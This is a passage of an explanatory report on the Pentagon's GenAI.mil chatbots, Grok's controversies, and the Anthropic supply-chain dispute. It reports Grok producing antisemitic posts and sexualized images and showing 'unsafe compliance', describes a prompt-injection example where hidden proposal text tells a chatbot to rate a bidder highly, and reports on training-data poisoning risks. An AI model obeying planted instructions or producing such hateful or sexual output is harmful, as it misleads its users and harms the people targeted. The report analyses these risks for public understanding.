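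The Pentagon was also willing to wait when it thought it worthwhile. Work on a version of ChatGPT that could handle sensitive information began in February, and staff got it at the end of August. People who want to move quickly and people who want more testing therefore disagree more about what to test for and how long to take than about whether to test.

### How staff received GenAI.mil in December 2025

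DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here*, published a little over a week after the site opened, is the most detailed account of what staff thought. The reporters spoke to people ranging from junior service members to senior officials, most of whom asked for anonymity because they weren't authorized to talk to the press. They were reacting to Gemini and to how the Pentagon had introduced it. Their comments show the range of opinion at the time, but not how common each view was.

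Some staff took the pop-up for a cyberattack, and others suspected a cybersecurity test, according to Lopez. In his memo, Hegseth told everyone that AI should be in their "battle rhythm every single day" and be their "teammate". Several people found this too vague. They wanted to know what they should use the tool for, who could see their questions and how far they could trust the answers.

A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force, who said the tool had "literally been shoved into our face", had decided not to use it until the Pentagon explained how it fitted into specific jobs. A reservist used it to help write 60-day training plans. The results were fine, but they lacked military terminology and contained some "AI slop", or generic filler. The reservist still expected the tool to save time eventually.

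Others were happier. A senior Army official called Gemini one of the best models the military had provided, if not the best. An infantry corporal had used it to write standard operating procedures, a unit's step-by-step instructions for routine tasks, and said it had covered things the corporal hadn't thought of. The corporal's superiors were pleased with the results, but the corporal also said that people had to proofread and check everything.

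Some of the harshest comments came from people who already worked with military AI. One defense official said colleagues were "furious" that the new site could do less than NIPRGPT, which the department was shutting down. The Pentagon has since added a lot to GenAI.mil, including newer Gemini models and the agent builder, so that complaint may no longer hold. There seems to be no comparable reporting yet on how staff have received ChatGPT Mil or Grok for Government.

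### False answers and overreliance

Chatbots sometimes give confident but false answers, known as hallucinations. When the Pentagon announced in February that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, Harper (2026) noted in *Pentagon adding ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI platform* that the press release did not address the risk of factual errors. The Department of War's August release does not address it either.

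The Pentagon has responded to this worry elsewhere. GenAI.mil reminds users to double-check its output. In December, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office said that connecting Gemini to Google Search "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations". The model is meant to look up relevant material before it answers, instead of relying only on its training data.

A defense official, however, told DefenseScoop that Gemini appeared to draw by default on stored web pages, which the official called "catastrophic for accuracy in any context". Earlier military tools had searched collections of documents that users chose. Users could switch off the web material, but the official thought most would not know to look for the setting.

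Looking things up can stop a model from inventing a regulation, but it can also lead the model to repeat an outdated or mistaken web page. Which effect is larger depends on the question and the sources, and the Pentagon could measure it by testing the chatbot on real staff questions with known answers. ChatGPT Mil's "Offline Search" raises a similar question about what material it searches. Its detailed citations should at least help people who check them find errors.

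The Next Web argued that hallucinations carry relatively little risk in this kind of office work, because a human reviewer can catch a wrong statistic in a draft. That is true of many documents, but some unclassified paperwork affects people's safety. Staff asked DefenseScoop whether it was acceptable to use a chatbot to assess the risks of a rifle range or analyze the weather before a drone flight, and who would be to blame if an unnoticed error led to an injury.

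Human review also takes up some of the time the Pentagon hopes to save. Checking is easy to cut when an understaffed team still has to deliver a report. Glassman described staff as "pressurized" to use the tools. This doesn't mean they check carelessly, but it is a reason to include checking time in any claim about efficiency.

Some staff worried that troops would never learn to write or do administrative tasks on their own. The corporal who liked the tool did not want officers to let it make decisions for them, because human judgment was "going to help me get home to my wife and kid in wartime". Because these worries are about habits, it would take years to find out whether they are justified.

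In June, when asked about errors, Michael said that there is "risk in everything" and that GenAI.mil has guardrails. He compared the site to a web browser, which staff can also misuse and which also has rules. The comparison works for misuse but less well for accuracy, because a browser shows a page that somebody else wrote, while a chatbot writes new text that may go straight into an official document.

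### Data leaks and attacks through inputs

Early on, Pentagon security officials worried that AI companies would store what staff typed and use it to train their models, according to Breaking Defense. The separate government environment and OpenAI's promise about training address this concern fairly directly.

Another concern is who inside the government can see the data. Tyler Saltsman, an Army veteran who founded EdgeRunner AI, which sells AI systems to the military, told DefenseScoop in December that people naturally paste in too much to get a better answer, including internal emails and details of plans or tactics. Saltsman has a commercial interest in the subject, but several service members and officials had similar concerns. Some wanted clear rules on how long the site keeps their prompts and who can read the logs. By May staff had uploaded more than 6.9 million documents, so a single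 intruder or a badly set permission could expose a great deal.

Attackers may also be able to manipulate a chatbot through the material it reads. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a document or web page, hoping the model will follow them. A company bidding for a contract could, for example, put invisible text in its proposal telling the chatbot to rate it highly. An employee who asked the chatbot for a summary would see nothing unusual. A secure network doesn't prevent this, because the employee uploads the file on purpose.

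The danger is greater with agents, which may act on what they read. By late June staff had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of them, according to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. In April the NSA (2026), which also helps test models for GenAI.mil, joined Australian and other agencies in publishing guidance on adopting agents carefully. The guidance covers defense, as well as the risks that agents inherit from language models. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* reported a broader warning from AI and safety engineering experts that commercial AI gives adversaries more weaknesses to exploit in military systems.

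When reporters or critics raise security concerns, the Pentagon usually points to the Level 5 accreditation, which doesn't cover how a model behaves. In its commentary on the launch, SecureWorld asked whether military versions of chatbots really differ from the commercial ones or "inherit the same underlying model risks behind a government login page". The question applies to all three chatbots, though SecureWorld was writing mainly about Grok, which has a troubled record.

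The Pentagon's other main reply is training. DefenseScoop's sources said in December that they had received no formal training, although Lopez reported then that online training was available. Michael said that by June, 50,000 people had signed up for training and there was a waiting list. That is about one in thirty of the 1.5 million people who had used the site by then, though others may have used the online material. Lopez reports that the Pentagon now offers live and on-demand courses on each of the three chatbots.

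Before the launch, US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the annual defense policy law, had given the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a department-wide AI security policy covering data leaks, prompt injection and staff training. The law also requires a review of how well the department's current practices work, including the cybersecurity risks of authorized and unauthorized AI software.

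The Pentagon had to send the results of the review to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026, the day it launched ChatGPT and Grok. This looks like a coincidence, since Congress set the deadline in December. NOTUS mentioned the review in its report on the launch but did not say whether the Pentagon had finished it. A separate provision, US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), requires the department to assess its major AI systems by 2028.

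## Objections to Grok in military work

Grok drew far more criticism than ChatGPT, most of it between July 2025 and March 2026, before Pentagon staff could use Grok on GenAI.mil. The critics were mainly civil society groups and Democrats in Congress, but press reports suggest that some government officials shared their doubts. Almost all the detailed evidence concerns the public chatbot, and the Pentagon has published little to show how much of it applies to Grok for Government.

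### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok posted a stream of antisemitic comments on X. It praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and singled out people with Jewish surnames. Six days later, xAI (2025) announced its Pentagon contract and a range of products for government customers.

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, called the contract "not just offensive" but "dangerous" in a floor speech on 15 July, according to the Congressional Record (2025). He wanted the Trump administration to explain how the deal came about and what it covered. GenAI.mil did not exist yet, so he was objecting to the Pentagon's use of Grok in general.

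A week later, a bipartisan group of senators and representatives, led by the Democrat Jacky Rosen and the Republican James Lankford, wrote to Musk about the public chatbot. They called xAI's failure to prevent hate speech "reckless, unacceptable, and antisemitic", according to Axios' *Lawmakers press Musk on Grok's antisemitic language* (2025). Jewish Insider reported that a separate group of Jewish House Democrats had written to the Pentagon about its plans for Grok, asking whether anyone had verified that Musk could not change the government version's answers or see sensitive material in it.

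xAI apologized for the posts and sent the lawmakers a reply. Tom Suozzi, a Democratic congressman from New York, told Jewish Insider he was "encouraged" by how thorough it was, but still warned AI companies to guard against bigoted output.

FedScoop, a news site about federal technology, cited a Wired report that the GSA, the federal purchasing agency, had dropped a separate planned agreement with xAI because of the posts. The GSA did reach an agreement with xAI in September, after the agency's AI safety team had analyzed Grok 3 and Grok 4 and tried to reproduce the problems, an official told FedScoop.

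### Mockery in December 2025

When the Pentagon announced in December that Grok would join its "AI arsenal", some writers mocked the decision. Boing Boing's *Hegseth adds Grok to US “AI arsenal,” enemies reportedly dying of laughter* compared Grok to a "sarcastic reply guy" who had learned everything from X. Its main joke was the contrast between the warlike announcement and the office work the tool was for. The article is evidence of Grok's reputation, but not of how well it works.

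### Sexualized images and Hegseth's announcement

In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X used Grok to turn ordinary photos of women and children into sexualized images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million such images in a few days, including tens of thousands that showed children. *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) cited that estimate and traced similar problems back to 2024.

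Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok over the weekend of 10 January. On 12 January, Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X. The same day, Hegseth announced at SpaceX's base in Texas that Grok would go live on GenAI.mil "later this month". Good contrasted the Pentagon's welcome with the bans abroad in *Department of War AI will not be woke*. The Pentagon did not immediately answer NPR's questions about Grok's problems.

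French authorities searched X's Paris offices in February. The European Union also opened an investigation. Three U.S. senators had already asked for X and Grok to be removed from app stores, according to eWeek's *‘Not Woke’: Pentagon Embraces Elon Musk’s Grok AI Despite Global Backlash* (2026). xAI limited its image tools to paying customers, which critics thought inadequate.

Six Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth on 9 February, in a letter published by Senator Ossoff's office (2026). They asked whether the Pentagon had reviewed these incidents before his announcement, whether it had compared Grok with other chatbots, and how it would keep racist conspiracy theories and sexual content out of Grok's answers. They wanted a response by 2 March, but none appears to be public.

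Branch, of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, argued that the administration was breaking its own rules. A July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only AI models that are reliable and objective, and White House guidance requires them to stop using high-impact AI if they cannot reduce its risks. An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation made a similar legal argument. In February, more than 30 groups signed Public Citizen's third letter asking the White House budget office to bar Grok from federal systems.

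### Hegseth's case for Grok

Hegseth did not mention the scandal in the main part of his speech, but he set out a standard for choosing models. According to the Department of War's transcript, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, he would judge them on whether they were accurate, relevant to the mission and free of "ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". He said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars" and that its AI "will not be woke".

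There is a reasonable argument for using a less restricted model in military work. Commercial chatbots sometimes refuse harmless requests because they mention weapons or violence, and a logistician who orders ammunition needs a chatbot that will discuss it. A model with fewer restrictions can also be useful in training. U.S. officials had found Grok good at imitating an adversary, for example in war games, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026).

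Most of Grok's critics complained about its hateful posts, sexual images and false claims, rather than its willingness to discuss war. The military doesn't need that kind of output. Hegseth's own standard includes factual accuracy, so a chatbot that repeats conspiracy theories would also fail his test.

Hegseth also said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely an AI system's behavior matches what people intend. He counted "test and evaluation" among the barriers the department would treat as operational risks, and created a team that can waive requirements not set by law. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) objected that the strategy he announced that day did not mention ethical AI use.

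### Reported doubts inside the government

On 27 February, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials at several agencies had raised concerns about Grok. Its sources were mostly anonymous, and the documents they described are not public.

The oldest warning came from the National Security Agency (NSA). In a classified review in November 2024, it found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with other models, including Anthropic's Claude. This discouraged some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. But the review took place eight months before xAI introduced Grok 4 to government customers as its "latest and most advanced model", and the newspaper's sources did not say what the concerns were.

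During the Biden administration, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office also declined to use Grok. Officials had trouble tracing the model's training data, thought its safeguards were weak and believed xAI had done too little red teaming (attacking its own system to find flaws). Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* lends some support to the complaint about training data, as it gave the company zero for disclosing how it acquires data.

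More recently, a team led by Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's head of responsible AI, circulated memos questioning whether Grok met government standards. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Johnson left in February, partly because he felt safety had become an afterthought. When the newspaper contacted him, Johnson pointed to a LinkedIn post praising his team.

The GSA's AI team had found that Grok, without extra safeguards, was too ready to do what users asked. Its safety failures were not limited to unusual cases, but reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". Josh Gruenbaum, a senior GSA official, replied that the agency had followed its procedures and would keep Grok available for agencies to buy. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell called xAI a "national champion" and expected Grok on GenAI.mil "in the very near future", though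 it arrived six months later.

Elizabeth Warren cited the newspaper's report in a letter to Hegseth in March. By then, the Pentagon had reportedly agreed to let xAI into classified systems, and Warren (2026) asked what would stop Grok from leaking secrets or contributing to mistaken targeting decisions. The August launch was for unclassified work, so her questions about targeting are less relevant to it than those about testing and data.

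### After the launch

SecureWorld published the fullest list of objections to Grok after 31 August on 1 September. The legal cases on the list concern the public chatbot or xAI, and nothing on it shows that the GenAI.mil version has caused problems. A British Labour MP filed a High Court claim in mid-2026, alleging that Grok had generated sexually explicit images of her. French prosecutors were investigating whether the deepfake controversies had been used to inflate xAI's valuation before a corporate deal. SecureWorld also mentioned reports that people inside xAI were worried about unresolved problems with child sexual abuse material.

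### What is known about the government version

xAI and the Pentagon have both described Grok for Government as a product for official use, but neither has explained how its behavior differs from that of the public chatbot. In July 2025, xAI offered "custom models" to "specific customers", along with engineers who hold security clearances. It did not say that GenAI.mil would get a custom model. In December, the Department of War said the systems would be "based on the Grok family of models".

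The Department of War said in its August release that Grok for Government is "engineered for secure, consistent enterprise use" and has Impact Level 5 accreditation. The accreditation distinguishes it from the public chatbot, but the release does not describe any content filters, test results or changes to the model. It also does not say who can change the model's instructions after launch.

The features listed in the release do not include image generation, which was at the center of the January scandal, or posting to X, where Grok's antisemitic comments appeared. If staff have neither feature, Grok could not repeat either scandal in the same form on GenAI.mil, but it could still give a biased or false answer in a private chat.

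### Offensive or biased output

The public Grok has produced hateful and sexual material, and xAI apologized for some of it. There are no published examples of Grok for Government doing so.

How much the July 2025 episode matters for the government version depends partly on its cause. xAI blamed a "code path update", a change to software around the model. In the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, blamed an updated system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot. Under either explanation, a government version with its own software and instructions might have avoided the problem. But the episode also shows that a small update can quickly change a chatbot's behavior, so the House Democrats' question about who controls the government version is a good one.

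In July 2025, Grok's account said xAI had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". A filter on posts to X would not protect someone using Grok on another site unless xAI added it there too.

Branch also worried about bias that is harder to spot than open hatred. He pointed to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons and was testing Grok for summarizing material and drafting documents. Summaries and drafts can influence how analysts see a problem, and GenAI.mil's users do similar work. The Pentagon could test for such bias by giving all three chatbots the same politically sensitive questions and comparing the answers.

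### Unreliable answers

In September 2025, Senator Warren complained that Grok had given wrong names, dates and details when people asked about historical events and natural disasters. *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025), published by her office, acknowledged that all generative AI makes such mistakes. Her more specific concern was that Musk had invited X users to help train Grok, and that some had responded with conspiracy theories and disinformation.

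That is a plausible reason to expect Grok to make more errors on political subjects, but it does not show that Grok is worse at summarizing a supply contract. In February, Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official now at the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, told The Wall Street Journal that he did not consider Grok and Claude "peers in performance" across everything the Pentagon needs. However, Claude isn't on GenAI.mil, and AI models improve quickly. The Pentagon has not named the version of Grok it uses, so outsiders cannot look up that version's scores on public tests.

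The reliability objection is therefore the weakest of the four against Grok in particular, because staff need to check Gemini's and ChatGPT's answers as well as Grok's.

### Security testing and access to data

Some evidence from government testing supports the security objection. People who had reviewed Grok "in the government setting" told The Wall Street Journal that in recent tests it was more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, the corruption of a model's training data with false or manipulated material. xAI has used posts from X for training, and almost anyone can post there, so an adversary could try to poison the data by posting on X. Moving the finished model to a secure server would not remove anything harmful it had already learned.

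Without the test results, it is hard to judge how serious the weakness is. The newspaper did not report which version of Grok the testers used, how much worse it did than other models, or whether xAI has since improved it. The Pentagon presumably examined Grok again before adding it to GenAI.mil, since the NSA helps test models for the site. Publishing even a short summary of that review would answer much of the criticism. Khlaaf argued in August 2025 that military systems have always needed independent assessment of their makers' claims, and Warren asked in March whether the Pentagon had done its usual testing.

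The six senators also asked whether X or any other company would have access to the prompts Pentagon staff type, Grok's answers or the logs. The August release contains no answer, and the promise about training data in Quiroz-Gutierrez's report covers only ChatGPT Mil.

Critics also cited a 2025 leak in which hundreds of thousands of conversations with the public Grok chatbot appeared in Google search results. A closed government network makes that kind of leak unlikely, so the episode is more relevant to xAI's care with data than to GenAI.mil.

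Keeping xAI away from the logs could have a drawback, though. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) describes how the company monitors the public's conversations with Grok on X and responds quickly when it sees a risk. If xAI cannot see conversations on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon has to monitor them itself, and it has not said whether it does.

Some coverage overstated the data problem. eWeek reported in January that the Pentagon's deal with xAI would combine military intelligence data with Grok's. In his speech, Hegseth ordered the department to make "all appropriate data" available for AI in general, but did not say Grok would receive all of it. On GenAI.mil, the more immediate risk comes from what staff upload.

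### Musk's conflicts of interest

The fourth objection is about Grok's owner, Elon Musk. In 2025, he led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which cut federal spending and staff, while his companies did business with the government. That May, Reuters' *Musk's DOGE expanding his Grok AI in U.S. government, raising conflict concerns* (2025) reported that DOGE was using Grok to analyze government data. Two sources said DOGE staff had also told Homeland Security officials to use Grok, although the department had not approved it. Ethics specialists told Reuters that DOGE's use of Grok could give Musk valuable information about federal contracts, but Reuters could not establish what data DOGE had put into it.

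The Pentagon contract followed in July. Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, noted the irony of Musk's company then receiving one. A former Pentagon contracting official said that xAI's inclusion "came out of nowhere" after the department had spent months considering other companies. Warren asked whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he worked for the government.

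These facts justify an investigation, but they do not show that Musk influenced the award. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic received contracts with the same ceiling. By September 2025, FedScoop was also calling Musk a "former ally and adviser" of Trump, which makes political favoritism a less obvious explanation for the July contract.

The relationship looked closer in January, when Hegseth praised Musk on stage and promised to clear away bureaucracy "Elon style". IBTimes UK's *Musk Hosts Defense Secretary At SpaceX Days After $739M Contract* noted that the visit came just after SpaceX won a large launch contract. A government that depends on a product also has more reason to protect the company that makes it. In June, the Justice Department told a court that Grok's continued availability was a matter of "paramount national security" (Kanu, 2026, *Trump DOJ supports Musk-owned data center in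 suit by NAACP*).

SpaceX's purchase of xAI created a more concrete conflict of interest, because Grok's owner now also competes for Pentagon contracts. The August release suggests that staff who buy equipment could use Grok for market research. Someone comparing rocket or satellite companies might therefore give a SpaceX product sensitive information about SpaceX's rivals, or ask it which company to choose. The six senators asked about SpaceX's access a week after the merger. The Pentagon could largely resolve the conflict by publishing the contract terms on who can see the data and telling staff not to use Grok for purchases SpaceX is bidding on.

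## Who sets the limits on military use: OpenAI's terms and Claude's absence

Claude was not part of the August launch, but eight of the twelve reports compared earlier mentioned its maker, Anthropic, partly because of the timing. AP (2026) reported that Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, had ruled against the Pentagon on the night of Thursday, 27 August. The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil the following Monday.

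The dispute also began with GenAI.mil. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic started discussing whether to put Claude on the site, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon told the company that it would have to drop all its restrictions and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses". Reporters therefore had to cover what Anthropic had refused if they wanted to explain why the site had three chatbots and not four.

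### The two uses Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser rules than it gave the public, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

These limits existed only in contracts, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or block a forbidden use. For a long time, the Pentagon did not treat the limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 it authorized Claude for data up to Impact Level 5, the level the chatbots on GenAI.mil now have. Claude was therefore not kept off the site for lack of security accreditation.

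Between December 2025 and early March 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". An agency could use a model to combine scattered records on millions of people, more than any team of analysts could read.

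Hegseth had meanwhile extended the demand to every contract for AI services, ordering officials in a 9 January memo to include "any lawful use" language. The blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, called the wording "highly unusual".

When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. On 26 February, Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good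 conscience" agree.

### The supply-chain risk label

The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He announced the supply-chain label and said no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense. The formal designation of 3 March was narrower and excluded the company from supplying national security systems. Two days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

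Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. He also wrote that its leaders had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, had become "increasingly hostile" in the press, and had wanted an "approval role" in operational decisions.

The last charge would worry any commander. Michael later said it referred to a December 2025 meeting where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. Without such a call, the contract would have barred the use, so the offer looks more like a clumsy concession than a demand for control. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage rules.

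### The two lawsuits

Hegseth used two laws to exclude Anthropic, so the company filed two cases on 9 March 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* gives most of the dates for the Washington case.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Lin | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, three judges |
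| Law Hegseth used | Section 3252, a power over purchases for national security systems that dates from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early decision | 26 March: Lin suspends the measures | 8 April: the judges refuse to suspend the label |
| Main ruling | 27 August: Anthropic wins on most claims | 25 September: the Pentagon wins, 2–1 |
| Afterwards | Lin's order permanently blocks the label under this law | 13 October: Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

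Under Section 3252, a supply-chain risk is the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin saw no sign that Anthropic was an adversary. The company had shown with uncontradicted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Government lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version, although the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before use.

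Lin also compared the Pentagon's words with its conduct. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them in public, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. But she did not rule on whether Anthropic's two limits were wise, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means, as MeriTalk noted.

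The judges in Washington were more willing to trust the Pentagon. In April they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in the military's choice of AI during a war. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

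At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The same worry applies to ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, and in the California case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. The argument against Anthropic in particular therefore depends on what the company might choose to do. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in September, said at the hearing that she saw no evidence of "maliciousness" and called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

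The ruling for the Pentagon worried some lawyers and businesses. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the judges had widened the meaning of "supply chain risk" and left contractors less sure where they stand. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objected that the majority had used a dictionary for key parts of its reasoning, when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. Anthropic told the full court that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

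By 20 November, the full court had not announced whether it would take the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. For now, the September decision lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems, despite Lin's order.

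The launch coverage appeared between the two main rulings, so readers who followed the story only in the first days of September would have learned that Anthropic had won. Only some reports, including Gizmodo's, mentioned that a second case was still open. Even a final victory for Anthropic would not by itself put Claude on GenAI.mil, because the Pentagon would still have to want it there.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

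On 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon covering classified systems. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes part of the contract and lists three "red lines", two of which match Anthropic's.

The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic would not accept without exceptions. It also adds limits, most of which refer to existing law or policy. OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on the surveillance wording in the table a few days later, and OpenAI published it on 2 March.

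| OpenAI's red line | Published contract wording | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" | Covers intentional use, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| No directing autonomous weapons | "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons" | Applies where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
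| No high-stakes automated decisions | nor to "assume other high-stakes decisions" | Applies where the same rules require a human to approve the decision |

The surveillance clause is the firmest of the three. It also prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans with personal data the government has bought, which partly addresses Amodei's worry about gaps in the law. It gives less guidance on what should happen when staff collect information on Americans by accident, a problem Amodei had also raised.

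The weapons clause is weaker than the red line it is meant to protect, because it would not forbid OpenAI's system from directing a weapon if no law or policy required human control of that weapon. The contract also cites Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon can change. OpenAI says the contract fixes the rules as they stood at signing. The published text gives the directive's date, January 2023, but the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" with no date. Lawyers would need to see the rest of the contract to know whether OpenAI is right.

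OpenAI also relies on safeguards beyond the wording of its terms. It provides its models only through the cloud and does not install them on weapons or other devices. It says fully autonomous weapons would need models installed on the device. It runs its own safety system, which includes programs called classifiers that check for forbidden uses. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also take part, and OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

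Compared with Anthropic, OpenAI accepted looser language but says it has better means of enforcing it. This may protect more than a strict rule that nobody can check, but that depends on how well the safety system works, and OpenAI did not publish any tests of it in its announcement. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to Anthropic's staff that a news site obtained. He was hardly neutral, since he wrote it just after his company had lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI.

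OpenAI told the government that its rival Anthropic should not be labeled a supply-chain risk and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

### Whether OpenAI's limits cover ChatGPT Mil

NOTUS noted that the Pentagon did not say in its August release whether these restrictions apply to ChatGPT Mil. The release lists "planning" among the tool's uses, but NOTUS could not tell whether that included military operations. When it asked about uses such as targeting and intelligence analysis, an official cited only the tools' Impact Level 5 certification, which covers what data staff may enter but not what they may do with it.

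OpenAI's statements leave it unclear whether its red lines apply to GenAI.mil. When it announced the GenAI.mil version on 9 February, OpenAI promised safeguards "supporting all lawful uses" and mentioned no red lines. At the launch, Joe Larson of OpenAI told DefenseScoop that ChatGPT Mil was "grounded in our national security principles" and came with "clear safeguards" and "meaningful human judgment". OpenAI published the red lines nearly three weeks after the announcement, as part of its agreement on classified systems. It wrote then that they "guide our work" with the department, which suggests that they cover everything OpenAI sells to the Pentagon.

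OpenAI most likely considers itself bound by the same limits on GenAI.mil. Only the contract for ChatGPT Mil could show whether the Pentagon has agreed to them there. Enforcement is also uncertain. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT Mil runs in a government cloud, so the argument that weapons need a model on the device may apply here too. But it has not said whether its cleared staff can watch for misuse on GenAI.mil.

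In March, OpenAI said the Pentagon had confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. That is hard to reconcile with the launch, because GenAI.mil is for the department's whole workforce and the NSA is part of the department. Either the promise covers only classified systems, or some staff should not have ChatGPT Mil. The Pentagon or OpenAI could clarify which is true.

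The terms for Grok are even less clear. Gizmodo reported that SpaceX, like OpenAI, had agreed to "lawful operational use" on classified networks, but NOTUS described company limits only for OpenAI. Hegseth's January memo applies to all AI contracts, so Grok for Government presumably comes with "any lawful use" terms too.

### Reactions from AI company staff and customers

Much of the documented reaction from inside the industry is about the government's punishment of Anthropic and dates from March and April 2026, months before the launch. On 13 March, employees of OpenAI and Google, writing "in their personal capacities", filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, and they filed again in April. In California, 38 people from major AI companies warned Lin that the government's actions could "chill open deliberation" among those who best understand how AI might be misused.

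Those employees were defending a competitor, which gives their view some weight. But OpenAI also opposed the label, so its staff were not defying their employer on that point. The briefs do not show how many employees shared these views or what they thought of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil.

Business customers reacted mainly to the risk of being associated with Anthropic. More than a hundred contacted the company to express what it called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration. These accounts come from Anthropic's evidence, but the government did not dispute that defense contractors had begun to reconsider their use of Claude.

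Anthropic's other supporters in the Washington case included former military service secretaries, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, the ACLU and the libertarian Cato Institute. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) said it had filed the only outside brief for the government. This imbalance reflects who chose to file briefs, and someone can oppose the label without supporting Anthropic's limits.

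### Government, companies or Congress

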